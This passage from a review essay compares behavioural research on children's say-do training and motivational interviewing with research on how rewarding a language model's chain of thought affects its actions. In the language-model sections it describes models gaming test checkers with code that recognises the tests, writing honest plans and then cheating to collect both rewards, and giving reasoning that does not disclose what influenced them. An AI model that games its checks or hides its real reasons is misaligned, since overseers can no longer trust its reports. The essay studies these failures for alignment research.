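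One likely reason is that the training did not carry over to other behavior as researchers had hoped. Lloyd noted that it made words and deeds agree, but that this did not always extend usefully to untrained acts. Training children to keep promises was supposed to save work, because a child who had learned to keep promises in general would not need separate training for sharing, sitting still and finishing homework. A teacher who has to train each act separately might as well reward the act itself, without asking for a promise. Lloyd proposed reviving the field by combining it with research on compliance and on self-instruction, in which people learn to talk themselves through a task.

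### Does a promise help the habit spread or last?

A 1990 experiment gives some reason to keep the promise as part of the training. Ward and Stare, whose work Henninger-McMahon describes, gave six children correspondence training and taught six others to follow an adult's instruction to play with a toy. Both methods worked while the rewards lasted, but the groups differed more afterwards.

| Result | Children who promised | Children who followed instructions |
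|---|---|---|
| Played more with the target toy during training | 6 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Matched word and deed with another unpopular toy | 5 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Kept playing above the starting level when only statements earned rewards | 5 of 6 | 1 of 6 |

If the promise made no difference, chance would produce a gap in its favor as large as the one in the bottom row about 4 percent of the time, and as large as the one in the middle row about 12 percent. Children in the promise group may also have kept playing simply because they could notice little change when the experimenters stopped requiring play, since they had been making statements and earning rewards all along. Two of the five who kept playing eventually stopped. The girl in Ruth Baer's 1985 study also kept performing an act for a while after it became optional.

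Eleven years later, Luciano and colleagues looked more closely at how the habit spreads. They began with 20 preschoolers who could tell whether an adult had done what they said, and kept the 11 who did not yet match their own words and deeds. Giving these children tokens for stating a plan had no effect on whether they followed it. The researchers then rewarded matches on a single task, touching the figure the child had named. The children needed 14 to 51 trials to reach the required run of correct matches, and two succeeded only after the experimenter began taking away all their tokens for a mismatch.

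Over the next 25 trials, the rewards became less frequent. Five children kept saying their plans aloud, while six gradually switched to marking them with a sticker on paper, close to where they would act. All of them then did three new tasks. The table shows how many children matched on their first try.

| New task | Chance of matching by luck | Said the plan (5 children) | Marked the plan (6 children) |
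|---|---|---|---|
| Put a pencil on one of three shelves | 1 in 3 | 1 | 5 |
| Pick up one of three objects | 1 in 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Go to one of two colored doors | 1 in 2 | 1 | 4 |

The group that spoke made four matches out of 15, while choosing at random would have produced about six. So on their first tries these children showed no sign of having learned a general habit of keeping their word. The children who marked their plans made 14 matches out of 18, compared with about seven expected by chance.

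The children who spoke caught up quickly, and each of them matched on at least 75 percent of all the test trials. But the experimenters rewarded the first match on each new task with praise and a token, so the later matches reflect both the old training and a little new training. That may be good enough for a teacher, since one reward per task is easy to give.

The children who marked their plans also got extra help before each new task. An adult explained which sticker or card went with which act, for example that a child who planned to use the bottom shelf should take the bottom sticker, and quizzed the child until every answer was right. The children who said their plans aloud just answered the usual question about what they were going to do. Marking a plan may have worked better because an adult had just explained the connection between the plan and the act.

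### The one child who talked it through

DiCola and Clayton taught five autistic children, aged between four and a half and just over seven, to keep or break their word on cue. Three of them reached the main training. One shape meant "play with the toy you named" and another meant "play with a different one".

Only one of the three learned to do both reliably. Before playing, this child said things like "play only with the markers" or "play with not markers". With new shapes and no instructions or rewards, the child kept every promise when the signal meant to keep it, and broke 67 percent of promises when the signal meant to break them. The other two repeated less useful fragments, such as "play with same".

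The child who stated the rule and succeeded also seemed to have the most advanced language of the three and had learned the shapes fastest. The self-talk may therefore have come with greater ability rather than caused the success. An experimenter could test this by teaching the other two children to say the full rule aloud.

The baseline records make the results even harder to interpret. One of the unsuccessful children had played with the named toy on every trial before training, so that child already kept promises about toys and had trouble only with breaking them on cue. Another had been matching more and more often before training. All three matched less often when training started, perhaps because the adults had begun rewarding them for breaking their word on some trials.

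### Few of the studies are strong

Henninger-McMahon's review helps in judging how strong this evidence is overall. It covers 49 published reports, all using *single-case designs*, in which researchers track each person over time and change the procedure partway through. Reviewers scored each of the 220 tests from 0 to 4 for quality and rigor, counting rigor twice as much. Only 43 tests, about 20 percent, counted as high quality.

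Thirty-three of those 43 tests had positive results. None of the other ten showed that training made behavior worse. Some had too few data to be sure of an effect, in others the children already performed well before training, and in one study compliance training worked just as well. Correspondence training therefore often works when researchers test it carefully, but a count of successes doesn't show whether it works better than simply rewarding the act.

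Researchers had a second observer confirm what the children did in 94 percent of the reports, but measured whether the adults had followed the plan in only 12 percent. This is a serious weakness because if an adult who is supposed to reward only the statement also smiles when the child picks up the right toy, researchers can't separate the effect of rewarding talk from the effect of rewarding action.

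The review also leaves out unpublished work. A researcher who trains three children without success may never write it up, so the published success rate is probably too high. The review excludes children who were rewarded only for talk, so it does not assess the effect of those rewards alone.

Newer applications have continued to reward people for doing what they said they would do. Henninger-McMahon tried say-do training with a child who had autism and an eating disorder that severely limited what the child would eat. Independent eating rose substantially with one group of foods and moderately with two others. As in the 1970s work on sharing, the reward depended on the eating as well as the promise, so the child's words may have contributed little.

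### Praising children for speaking well of reading

Two later studies again rewarded children only for what they said. In earlier experiments, preschoolers had earned snacks for saying what they had done or would do. In the new studies, adults praised older children for saying good things about reading. Behavior analysts call the favorable part of such a remark an *autoclitic*, Skinner's term for words that qualify or comment on the rest of what a speaker says.

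In 2008, Hübner, Austin and Miguel worked with five children aged nine or ten. In four sessions, each child could choose among activities that included reading, and nobody rewarded reading. On four separate days, an experimenter praised every favorable remark the child made about reading. Four of the five then spent more of their free time reading.

Sheyab, Pritchard and Malady (2014) tried the same approach with four children aged nine to twelve whose main language was Arabic. In a multiple-baseline design, all four children read more after the praise.

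In total, eight of the nine children read more the second time. If each child had been equally likely to read more or less, at least eight would have read more about 2 percent of the time. The five children in the 2008 study would not be convincing alone, since at least four of five would read more by chance about 19 percent of the time.

The praise never depended on reading, so it could not have reinforced reading directly, as rewards often could have in correspondence training. But an adult who responds warmly whenever a child praises books also makes it obvious that she likes children to read. Neither study had a comparison group in which an adult talked warmly about reading without responding to the child's opinions, which would have shown whether the child's own remarks mattered.

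Age may be one reason this worked when rewarding talk with snacks had so often failed, since a ten-year-old has had far more practice than a four-year-old in acting on words. The choice of activity may also matter. The preschool experimenters picked toys that the children avoided, whereas a child who finds something nice to say about reading may already like it a little. This would fit Torgrud and Holborn's finding that shaped words have the most influence when the payoffs do not favor different behavior.

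### Children rewarded for telling the truth, or for not telling it

Athayde Neto (2022) tested whether a child's history of truthful talk affects the result. The study, *Relações empíricas entre o operante verbal autoclítico e o comportamento não verbal*, was a doctoral thesis supervised by Hübner at the University of São Paulo. Ten children aged eight to twelve had a tablet with five games and one reading app, and could use three of the six apps. An experimenter watched a copy of the screen from the next room, then came in, switched off the tablet and asked about each app.

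Five children earned stars for true answers, and the other five earned them for false answers. They could exchange the stars for things they liked. Once the children had learned which answers earned stars, the experimenter talked with each of them about reading and praised favorable remarks about it before the tablet came back on.

All five children who had been rewarded for telling the truth chose the reading app more than before, but only one of the five who had been rewarded for saying something false did. If six of the ten children were going to choose the app more regardless of their history, the chance that all five rewarded for telling the truth would be among them is 1 in 42.

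This result weakens the objection that the children were just pleasing the adult. Both groups heard the same kind of praise for the same kind of remark, and they made similar numbers of favorable remarks, between three and nine each. If the praise worked only by showing the children what the adult wanted, it should have worked in both groups. The result also fits the 1968 preschool finding that rewarding talk alone changed what children played with only after a period of rewarding true reports.

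The objection remains, though. A child who has earned stars for lying to an adult may conclude that the session is a game in which what people say has nothing to do with what anyone should do. That child might ignore the adult's hint as well as their own words.

The groups also differed before the praise began. The truth-tellers were already using the reading app a lot, so they may have liked reading more, and their praise for it may have been more sincere. The test also came right after the conversation. The 2008 study measured reading on different days, which is better evidence that the effect lasts beyond the session.

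### Getting clients to argue for change

A therapist hears about a client's drinking but cannot watch it, much like the teacher who only hears about a child's play. *Motivational interviewing*, which the psychologist William Miller introduced in the 1980s for people with drinking problems, relies heavily on what the client says. The therapist avoids lecturing and asks questions such as "What worries you about your drinking?" When the client says something in favor of change, such as "I can't keep missing work", the therapist asks for more and reflects it back.

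Statements like that are *change talk*, while statements in favor of carrying on, such as "drinking is the only way I relax", are *sustain talk*. According to the theory behind the method, a skillful therapist draws out more change talk, and the client's own arguments then help the client change. Catania and colleagues tested a similar idea with button pressing, but the rewards of drinking are much stronger than the few points a minute that pressing earned.

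There is good evidence that therapists respond selectively to what clients say. Behaviorist Book Club's *Functional analysis of the verbal interaction between psychologist and client* reproduces the abstract of a 2013 study by Ruiz-Sancho and colleagues, who analyzed 92 recorded sessions from 19 cases treated by nine behavior therapists. The therapists responded differently depending on whether clients' remarks moved toward or away from the goals of therapy, and the researchers suggested this might be shaping.

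Selective responses shape a client's talk only if the talk changes because of them. Clients who are getting better have more good news to report, so a therapist who welcomes good news will seem to be causing these reports. To show shaping, the therapist would have to vary the responses on purpose, as the experimenters did in 1982 when they began giving points for the opposite sentences.

Glynn and Moyers came close to this in 2010 with 47 students who were worried about their drinking. Within each session, the therapist alternated between drawing out change talk and exploring the circumstances in which the student drank. Students produced more change talk when the therapist tried to draw it out. Because the therapist decided when to switch, a student's growing motivation can't easily explain the pattern. But a person who hears "Why might you want to cut down?" will naturally answer with a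 reason for cutting down. The questions may therefore have produced the increase that a behavior analyst would credit to the therapist's approving replies, just as the adult's prompt in 1988 produced the effect credited to the promise.

### Small links between therapist, talk and drinking

Molly Magill and colleagues pooled the research on this chain in 2014, and again in 2018 with more studies, most of them about alcohol or drugs. They reported correlations, which run from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no straight-line relationship.

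In the 2014 analysis, clients whose therapists used more of the recommended skills produced more change talk, with a correlation of about 0.26. They also produced slightly more sustain talk, at about 0.10, though that figure could be due to chance. Some of the link with change talk may therefore reflect clients talking more overall. When the 2018 analysis used proportions, which correct for the amount of talk, the correlation between the therapist's skill and the client's share of change talk was only about 0.11.

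The link from talk to later behavior was also weak. A larger share of change talk was associated with less drinking, drug use or other risky behavior afterwards, with a correlation of about 0.16. When the two kinds of talk were measured separately, more sustain talk predicted worse results, with correlations of roughly 0.2, but the amount of change talk did not clearly predict what clients did. If these relationships are causal, a therapist would gain more by avoiding arguments that lead clients to defend their drinking than by encouraging statements against it.

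If the two correlations from 2018 were entirely causal, a therapist one standard deviation more skillful than average would improve a client's later behavior, by way of talk, by only 0.11 × 0.16, or about 0.02 standard deviations. The true effect could be larger. Therapists in these studies have usually had similar training, which leaves little difference in skill to measure, and errors in coding the talk also shrink the correlations. The effect could also be zero, because neither correlation has to be causal.

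### Motivation can produce both the talk and the change

A client who has already decided to drink less will probably say so in therapy and then drink less. The talk would predict the outcome even if it did not cause it. A hypothetical group of 100 drinkers shows how large this correlation can be.

| Before therapy | Drinkers | Speak mostly in favor of change | Later cut down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inclined to cut down | 50 | 40 | 30 |
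| Not inclined to cut down | 50 | 10 | 10 |

Suppose that within each row, people who speak in favor of change are no more likely to cut down than the others. Across the whole group, 26 of the 50 who speak in favor of change cut down, compared with 14 of the 50 who don't. The correlation is about 0.24, which is larger than the one Magill and colleagues found. Delta-P, the difference between those two rates, is also 0.24. But if a therapist persuaded all 100 people to speak in favor of change, the number who cut down would still be 40.

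This is the same problem as with the child who says "trains" because she already wants the trains. Shaping change talk may also make it a poorer guide to what the client will do, just as restricting the children's choices in 1990 made what they said a poorer guide to what they did. A client who learns that the therapist responds warmly to remarks about quitting has a reason to make them whether or not they are true.

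Researchers can try to allow for motivation by measuring it before therapy and comparing clients who started at the same level. But they usually rely on what clients say to measure motivation, and often to measure drinking as well. Reinforcement can distort such reports, as when children made false claims to earn Ribeiro's tokens. A urine or blood test, or an interviewer who has no connection with the therapist, would reduce this risk.

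A trial can avoid the problem of motivation by randomly choosing which clients have therapists who draw out change talk. Morgenstern and colleagues did this in 2012 with 89 problem drinkers. One group had full motivational interviewing. Another had therapists who were just as warm and accepting but left out the techniques for steering clients toward change talk. A third group tried to cut down without therapy. After eight weeks, all three groups had reduced their drinking by similar amounts.

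That result counts against the idea that change talk makes the method work, at least for people like these. But with about 30 drinkers in each group, the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit. The participants had also volunteered because they wanted to drink less, so a therapist's questions could add less. A trial with clients who are still undecided would be a better test.

Even a clear difference between the groups would leave some doubt about whether the clients' words caused it, because a therapist who asks about reasons for change may also make the client think harder or feel better understood. Therapists could not ethically repeat the reversal that made the button experiment convincing, because they would have to shape a drinker toward saying "I should drink more". A therapist could instead shape talk about one habit at a time, such as weeknight drinking and later weekend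 drinking, and see whether each habit changes only when talk about it does.

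## How training a language model's reasoning could change its actions

Researchers can delete or rewrite a language model's chain of thought, let the model continue from the altered text, and compare what it does over thousands of tries. This lets them measure directly how the written reasoning affects the model's actions, which is useful to a developer who hopes to change those actions by rewarding what the model writes beforehand. A therapist cannot run a similar test by replacing a client's sentence and seeing whether the client drinks less.

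### A guess sheet for a language model

Suppose a model has to repair a faulty program, and an automatic checker rewards the model if the program passes a set of tests. The model could plan honestly to find and fix the fault, or it could plan to game the tests by writing code that recognizes them and returns the expected answers, leaving the fault in place. If the checker cannot distinguish this code from a real fix, the developer might also reward the model for writing honest plans, hoping that honest code will follow. This resembles the 1982 button experiment.

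| Button experiment | Language model |
|---|---|
| Guess, such as "press slowly" | Stated plan in the chain of thought |
| Presses | Action, such as the code it submits |
| Points for the guess | Reward on the reasoning |
| Points for pressing | Outcome reward |
| Dictated sentence | Prompt that tells the model what plan to write |

No published work seems to map that experiment onto a model's training, so the table is only an analogy. Behavior analysts have come close. Schlinger, Blakely and Xiang, in *Reasoning Machines and Mediational Theory*, liken a chain of thought to the words people say to themselves while solving a problem. Ruiz and Cardona-Betancourt (2026), in *Prompt carefully! ChatGPT displays rule-based insensitivity to contingencies*, had four models repeatedly choose which of two opponents to play at rock-paper-scissors. After 40 rounds, the easier opponent became the harder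 one. When the prompt had described the first opponent as a weak player, all four models adjusted poorly to the change. But the experimenters supplied that rule, so it corresponds to telling people what to say rather than shaping what they say through reinforcement.

The comparison is imperfect because the students saw their points and could take full marks as a sign that "press slowly" was good advice. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the model doesn't receive its score as input. After the output is complete, the training program uses the score to adjust the model's *weights*, the numbers that determine its output. A reward for the plan therefore can't give the model information about the task the way the guess points may have for the students. But the same weights produce both the plan and the code, so an adjustment meant for one may alter the other.

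### Where the reward lands

Call the task *x*, the reasoning *c* and the action *a*. The model writes the reasoning first and then acts with that text in front of it. The probability of the whole output is therefore a product, in the form that *Unveiling and Causalizing CoT* (2025) gives for reasoning and answers:

p(*c*, *a* given *x*) = p(*c* given *x*) × p(*a* given *x*, *c*)

The first factor describes what the model says, and the second describes what it does after saying it.

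A common method of reinforcement learning estimates the *policy gradient*, the direction in which to move the weights to raise the average reward fastest. Let *g(c)* be the gradient of log p(*c* given *x*), the direction that makes this reasoning more likely. Let *g(a)* be the gradient of log p(*a* given *x*, *c*), the direction that makes this action more likely after this reasoning. The log probability of the whole output is the sum of these two log probabilities, so each sampled output contributes its reward multiplied by *g(c)* + *g(a)*. If *W* is the reward for the words and *D* the reward for the deed, the average update is as follows.

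| Reward falls on | Average update to the weights |
|---|---|
| Reasoning only | Average of *W* × *g(c)* |
| Action only | Average of *D* × *g(c)*, plus average of *D* × *g(a)* |
| Both | Average of (*W* + *D*) × *g(c)*, plus average of *D* × *g(a)* |

The first row has no *g(a)* term because the reward for a piece of reasoning is the same whatever action follows it. Making one action more likely makes the others less likely, and when all actions earn the same reward, these effects cancel on average. Rewarding only the reasoning therefore puts no direct pressure on which action follows a given plan.

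When an action succeeds, an outcome reward strengthens both the action and the reasoning that came before it, as the second row shows. In the 1982 study, the points for pressing never depended on the guess. Schlinger and colleagues point out that an outcome reward can reinforce faulty steps that happen to end in a correct answer. They prefer a *process reward*, which grades each step.

How strongly the outcome reward shapes the reasoning depends on whether the reasoning affects the model's actions. If the model would act the same way after any plan, every plan leads to the same expected reward, and the pushes on the reasoning cancel out. The outcome reward then favors no kind of plan, whether honest, dishonest or empty.

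### What a new plan is worth

Suppose training on the reasoning raises the share of honest plans from 0.4 to 0.9. If the model acts honestly after 95 percent of honest plans and 10 percent of gaming plans, the share of honest actions starts at 0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.10 = 0.44. It ends at 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.10 = 0.865. If those rates are instead 60 and 50 percent, the same improvement in plans raises the share of honest actions only from 0.54 to 0.59.

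The gain in each case is the change in saying multiplied by delta-P, a measure that behavior analysts proposed in 1987 for children's promises. The gain is 0.5 × 0.85 = 0.425 with the strong link and 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.05 with the weak one. This calculation assumes that the plan causes the action and that training does not change the link between them.

Either assumption can fail. The plan and the action may share a cause, as motivation was for the hypothetical drinkers. For example, if a model usually plans to be honest and then is honest on easy tasks, but rarely does either on hard ones, delta-P can be large even if changing the model's plans would not change its actions.

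Training can also change what the model does after a given plan, because the plan and the action share weights. The full change in honest action then has two parts:

change = (change in the share of honest plans) × (old delta-P) + (average change in honest action after a given plan)

The second part averages over the plans the model writes after training. Two invented cases show how much it can matter.

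| What training does, besides raising honest plans from 0.4 to 0.9 | Honest actions before | Honest actions after | Due to new plans | Due to acting differently after the same plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest action after an honest plan falls from 0.95 to 0.60, and stays at 0.10 after a gaming plan | 0.44 | 0.55 | +0.425 | −0.315 |
| Honest action rises from 0.60 to 0.80 after an honest plan and from 0.50 to 0.70 after a gaming plan | 0.54 | 0.79 | +0.05 | +0.20 |

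In the second case, the plans would account for a fifth of the improvement in actions, but someone who saw only that both had improved might credit the plans with all of it.

The first case is a particular danger when the two rewards conflict. If an honest plan earns one point and a gaming action earns one point, the model earns the most points by writing an honest plan and then gaming the task. A student in a 1982 button-pressing experiment could likewise write "press slowly", press fast and collect both sets of points. The outcome reward makes honest actions less common after honest plans, but it can do this only when the model writes an honest plan. Training the model to write honest plans more often therefore gives the outcome reward more chances to weaken the link between plans and actions. All else equal, that pressure is 2.25 times as great when 90 percent of plans are honest as when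 40 percent are.

### Cutting and editing the reasoning

A researcher can measure the causal link between a model's reasoning and its actions by changing the words of the reasoning while keeping the task the same. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) explains that if a model depends on a step, changing that step should predictably change the final output.

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested how often a language model's reasoning changed its answers. They gave a model with 175 billion weights eight sets of multiple-choice questions, cut its reasoning short after each sentence, and asked for an answer. The reasoning changed the answer less than 10 percent of the time on three sets of school science questions and more than 60 percent of the time on algebra problems.

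The researchers also inserted mistakes into the model's reasoning. In one problem, 30 percent of an imaginary population owned a television, and 24 percent of those owners had at least four. When they changed 24 to 20 in the model's working, the model calculated 6 percent instead of 7.2 percent and chose a different answer. The model did no better with rows of dots in place of its reasoning than with no reasoning, so extra computing time alone did not explain why reasoning helped.

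The model tended to rely on its reasoning most on tasks where reasoning improved its accuracy. Reasoning raised its accuracy on the algebra problems from 28 to 43 percent, while on the easiest science questions it scored 96 percent with or without reasoning. The pattern did not always hold, since reasoning barely improved accuracy on a set of logic questions but still often changed the answers. Lanham and colleagues also found that larger models relied on their reasoning less on most tasks.

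Their model is now very old, but researchers still use the method and have refined it. *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (2026) changes one intermediate value in a problem and checks whether the answer changes as it should. As a control, it also makes an edit that doesn't change the meaning. Without this control, a model whose answer changes after any edit could seem to follow its reasoning closely.

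Other researchers study whether models report what influenced them. In *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025), Chua and Evans put cues in the prompt and found that models trained to reason described the cues' influence much more reliably than other models did. But Chen, Benton and colleagues argued in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) that these models do not always report what influenced them. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) also found that models trained to reason were more faithful than other models, but not entirely faithful.

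A plan can steer an action without revealing everything behind it. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) tested this by inserting hints into the reasoning of three open models, and found that the reasoning affected their outputs but the models didn't acknowledge it. A developer who wants to change actions by changing plans needs the reasoning to have this effect but doesn't need it to be candid, though candor matters to someone who reads the reasoning to catch misbehavior.

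### Does an outcome reward strengthen the link?

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, measured how much a model's answers depended on its reasoning during training. They cut the reasoning off at successive points, compared the probability of the model's final answer at each point with its probability after the full reasoning, and averaged the differences into a score. They then trained a small model on 40 kinds of puzzle and problem, rewarding only the answers. The score fell on 19 of the 40. On 18 it ended below 0.1, meaning that the model had more or less settled its answer before it began to reason.

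Training the model to answer directly produced similar accuracy on tasks where the reasoning ended up both unimportant and too vague for another model to use. On the other tasks, accuracy was about 18 percentage points higher with reasoning than with direct answers. This agrees with the policy gradient, since an outcome reward does little to shape the reasoning when any reasoning leads to the same answer.

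Fu, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Correlation or Causation*, reached a more favorable conclusion. They replaced the reasoning with random text and, separately, added a misleading suggestion to the question. Ideally, the random text would change the answers and the misleading suggestion would not. Two models trained with outcome rewards showed this pattern on five of six tasks each. Three models that had learned to copy a stronger model's reasoning showed it on three of six, and ordinary models on about 30 percent of tasks. The finished models they compared differ in more than their training, but Fu and colleagues also report that the link between reasoning and answers strengthened during their own training runs.

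The choice of tasks probably explains part of the disagreement. Fu and colleagues used mathematics and logic problems, where writing out the steps can help a model reach the answer. The 2026 study also found that reasoning became more important on some tasks of this kind, such as advanced geometry, but less important on tasks like rearranging a grid of numbers, where the model could improve by finding a shortcut. An outcome reward seems able to strengthen the link between reasoning and answer when the task makes that link useful, but it doesn't reliably create one.

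Yu and colleagues also found two ways to increase the reasoning's influence. In one, they took eight tasks on which the reasoning had almost no influence and fine-tuned the model on a stronger model's reasoning, leaving out the answers. When they used 64 of these examples and then trained the model with outcome rewards, the importance score reached about 0.4, compared with about 0.05 without the examples. Accuracy also improved.

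Their other method added the importance score itself to the outcome reward, which raised the score without reducing accuracy. This extra reward is the nearest equivalent to correspondence training, but it is stricter in one way, because it depends on how much the answer changes when the words are missing. A model earns little extra reward if it would have given the same answer anyway, whereas a child could earn a snack for keeping a promise to play with the blocks even if the promise made no difference.

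### Stating a decision is not the same as deriving one

Most of these experiments measured answers to questions. A model working as an *agent* acts step by step in some environment, and its actions have to follow the plan it wrote.

Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, compared what language models wrote while playing poker with what they did. Each model estimated its chance of winning, compared it with the cost of staying in the hand, restated a rule for using the two figures and wrote a decision such as "raise" or "call". When a model labeled its decision clearly, its action contradicted the label only 0.7 to 1.8 percent of the time. A cruder method, which searched the text for phrases like "should raise", found a mismatch of 22 to 26 percent, mainly because it counted options that the models mentioned and then rejected.

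The models went wrong earlier, when they turned the figures into a decision. In one case, a model put its chance of winning at 42 percent and the cost at 16.7 percent of the pot. Under its own rule, it should have raised, but it wrote "call" because the hand seemed marginal. All but one of Claude Haiku 4.5's 218 such errors were on the cautious side. Telling the model to apply the rule mechanically cut these errors from 13.9 to 6.8 percent of decisions.

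This resembles the 1985 button results. "Raise" names the action, as "press fast" did, while stating the chance of winning leaves the player to work out what to do. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025) describes a similar gap between reasoning and action in a task where a model chose among options with uncertain payoffs. The model identified the right option in its written calculations 89 percent of the time, but did not always choose it. A developer would probably do better to reward plans that name the action than reasoning that only describes the situation correctly.

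The close match between label and action in poker doesn't prove that the label controls the action, because Wang did not edit the reasoning. Something earlier may have determined both. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, using a simple maze where a model had to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. When they inserted reasoning from one decision into another and forced an immediate choice, the model tended to follow the inserted reasoning.

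They also interrupted the model at many points in its reasoning and made it choose a direction. The probability of the move it would eventually make rose from 0.35 in the first tenth of the reasoning to 0.92 in the last quarter. In the median case, the preferred move stopped changing about halfway through. When the model stated a choice in its reasoning, its preference had almost always settled before then, typically by 523 tokens (words or parts of words). *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) found across nine models that reasoning commonly continues after the answer is settled.

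So the reasoning can affect the action even if the sentence announcing the plan comes too late to affect it. A scorer that checks only that sentence may teach the model to change the announcement without changing the earlier reasoning. The policy gradient credits all of the reasoning for a good announcement, but changing one late sentence may be the easiest way to get the reward.

Long tasks add another difficulty, because the model must keep to its plan over many actions. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) treats departing from a declared plan as a separate failure from choosing a bad plan.

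### Where the gains went in trained agents

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do CoT Training Gains Land in LLM based Agents?*, came closest to separating the two routes by which training on reasoning could change actions. They trained open models on simulated household tasks, school science tasks and tasks that involved using software functions. The models learned to write reasoning and then act, mainly by imitating successful examples and in some runs by reinforcement learning.

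At successive stages of training, the researchers compared the actions each model chose after reasoning with those it chose when made to act at once. Both kinds of action improved, and the gap between them stayed about the same. The gap should have widened if training had mainly taught the models to reason their way to better actions. Reasoning still helped, but the models kept much of their improvement from training even when they acted without reasoning.

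Liu and colleagues then gave the models reasoning that supported a different action. Models later in training were more likely to ignore it and do what they would have done from the prompt alone. In terms of the worked example, delta-P shrank. If the substituted reasoning didn't fit the situation, ignoring it may partly reflect skill, since a better agent ought to ignore bad advice. However, the steady gap between acting with and without reasoning doesn't depend on this test.

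The length of the prompt may explain both results. An agent's prompt includes its instructions and a history of events, which often indicate the next action without further reasoning. Between 73 and 85 percent of the training signal from the action fell on the prompt, and the rest fell on the model's own response. With short mathematics and medical questions, agreement between the actions chosen with and without reasoning did not increase during training. The maze agent, which followed transplanted reasoning, also had no history of earlier moves in its prompt.

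Liu and colleagues tried to protect the link by leaving the final action out of the update on 30 percent of the training examples. Under reinforcement learning, this keeps *D* × *g(c)* for those examples and drops *D* × *g(a)*. Training still strengthens reasoning according to the outcome, but it no longer directly adjusts the action. With this change, one 4-billion-weight model's success rate on unfamiliar household tasks rose from 0.44 to 0.52. In tests with substituted reasoning, the models' tendency to stick with the action suggested by the prompt also stopped increasing. The advantage of reasoning before acting generally grew on the household and science tasks, but results were mixed for software functions.

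## 2024 to 2026: experiments that trained a model's words and measured its deeds

The agents that Liu and colleagues trained learned to reason and to act at the same time, so it is hard to say what the reasoning contributed. A cleaner test would train only what a model says and then measure what it does. Few researchers have done this, and the two closest attempts got different results. Models trained to state a different opinion mostly kept making the same choices, but a model trained to give ethical advice became much less likely to misbehave.

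### Reversing an opinion

In *Large Language Models Often Say One Thing and Do Another*, Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) assembled 1,225 pairs of multiple-choice questions. One question in each pair asks directly about an opinion, a value or a point of economic theory. The other usually describes a situation and asks what the model would do. For example, one question asks whether children should learn to compete or to cooperate. Its partner casts the model as a summer camp counselor choosing between an obstacle course for individual competitors and a team challenge.

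The twelve models tested, all now old, gave matching answers to 49 to 76 percent of the pairs, and GPT-4 Turbo matched most often. Random answers would match on half the pairs.

The training experiment used the questions on opinions and values that have no right answer. The researchers trained small open models to give the opposite of their original answers. In some runs they trained only the stated opinions, and in others only the choices. They used supervised fine-tuning, then a method that teaches a model to prefer one answer to another. Like the reversals of 1982, reversing the answers makes it unlikely that a match between word and deed is just an old habit.

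The trained answers changed far more than the untrained answers they were paired with. Many of the untrained answers that did change moved in the wrong direction. Which direction is wrong depends on where the model started.

| Before training | Training teaches the model to say | If the choice follows the opinion, it should |
|---|---|---|
| Says "cooperate", picks the team challenge | "Compete" | Switch to the obstacle course |
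| Says "cooperate", picks the obstacle course | "Compete" | Stay the same |

A model that abandons the obstacle course in the second case has moved away from its new opinion, so counting every changed choice as a success would exaggerate how much words influence deeds.

Xu and colleagues suggest that the knowledge behind a model's statements and the knowledge behind its choices are not stored in one shared place. The result may have a simpler explanation, since the answers were single letters and a model could learn to answer "A" to the question about competition without learning anything relevant to summer camps. The effect was stronger for the answers that changed early in training, which may be the ones that were easiest to change.

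The model also made its choice without its trained opinion in its context, because each question was asked separately. In contrast, a student in 1982 wrote "press slowly" and pressed the buttons a few minutes later, presumably remembering the sentence. Training on opinions could therefore change the model's choices only through the shared weights, and the experiment provides little evidence about what would happen if the model restated its new opinion just before choosing.

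Xu and colleagues tried something similar without retraining the models. They asked each model to state the belief behind a choice before making the choice. Agreement between the choices and the answers to the direct questions rose by three or four percentage points in three models and fell by one point and six points in the other two. The models often stated a reasonable belief that fit the choice but differed from the one they had stated elsewhere.

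The "deeds" in these experiments are also a kind of talk. Choosing the obstacle course has no consequences for the model, and nobody sets one up. The nearest equivalent in the preschool would be asking a child what a boy in a story should play with, which is a weaker test than watching what the child takes from the toy shelf.

*The Personality Illusion* found a similar split when the words came from a prompt instead of training. Giving a model a persona changed how it described itself on personality questionnaires, as intended, but had little or inconsistent effect on its behavior. The persona is comparable to the dictated sentences in the 1982 experiment, which also had an unreliable effect on button-pressing.

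### Adding situations that fit the opinion

The answers agreed more often when Xu and colleagues added material to the training. In one version they repeated each question four times, and in another they reworded it. In a third, they used another model to generate four sets of matching examples, which tied each belief to new situations. The table shows the share of pairs on which the answers agreed.

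| Model | Before this training | Questions repeated | Questions reworded | Matching situations added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.86 |
| ChatGLM3-6B | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.63 |

Matching situations raised agreement by 14 to 20 points, while repetition raised it by 4 to 8. But examples of how to act on a belief train what the model does as well as what it says. Rogers-Warren and Baer had a similar worry in 1976, that rewarding true reports of sharing also rewarded the sharing itself.

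The paper also argues that the training developers normally give a model before release makes its words and deeds less consistent, but the result depends on the measure. On plain agreement, three of the five open models improved with this training and two got worse. The evidence for the claim comes from comparing the probabilities that a model assigns to each option, where every released version scored lower than its untrained counterpart. The untrained models scored high largely because they were close to undecided on both questions, which made their probabilities similar, and it seems odd to call that consistency.

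### Honest answers, more cheating

Training a model to state an opinion may do little to change its actions. Training its reasoning could do more, because the model writes its reasoning immediately before it acts. Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025), in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, trained a model on examples in which every final answer was honest but some of the reasoning was about cheating.

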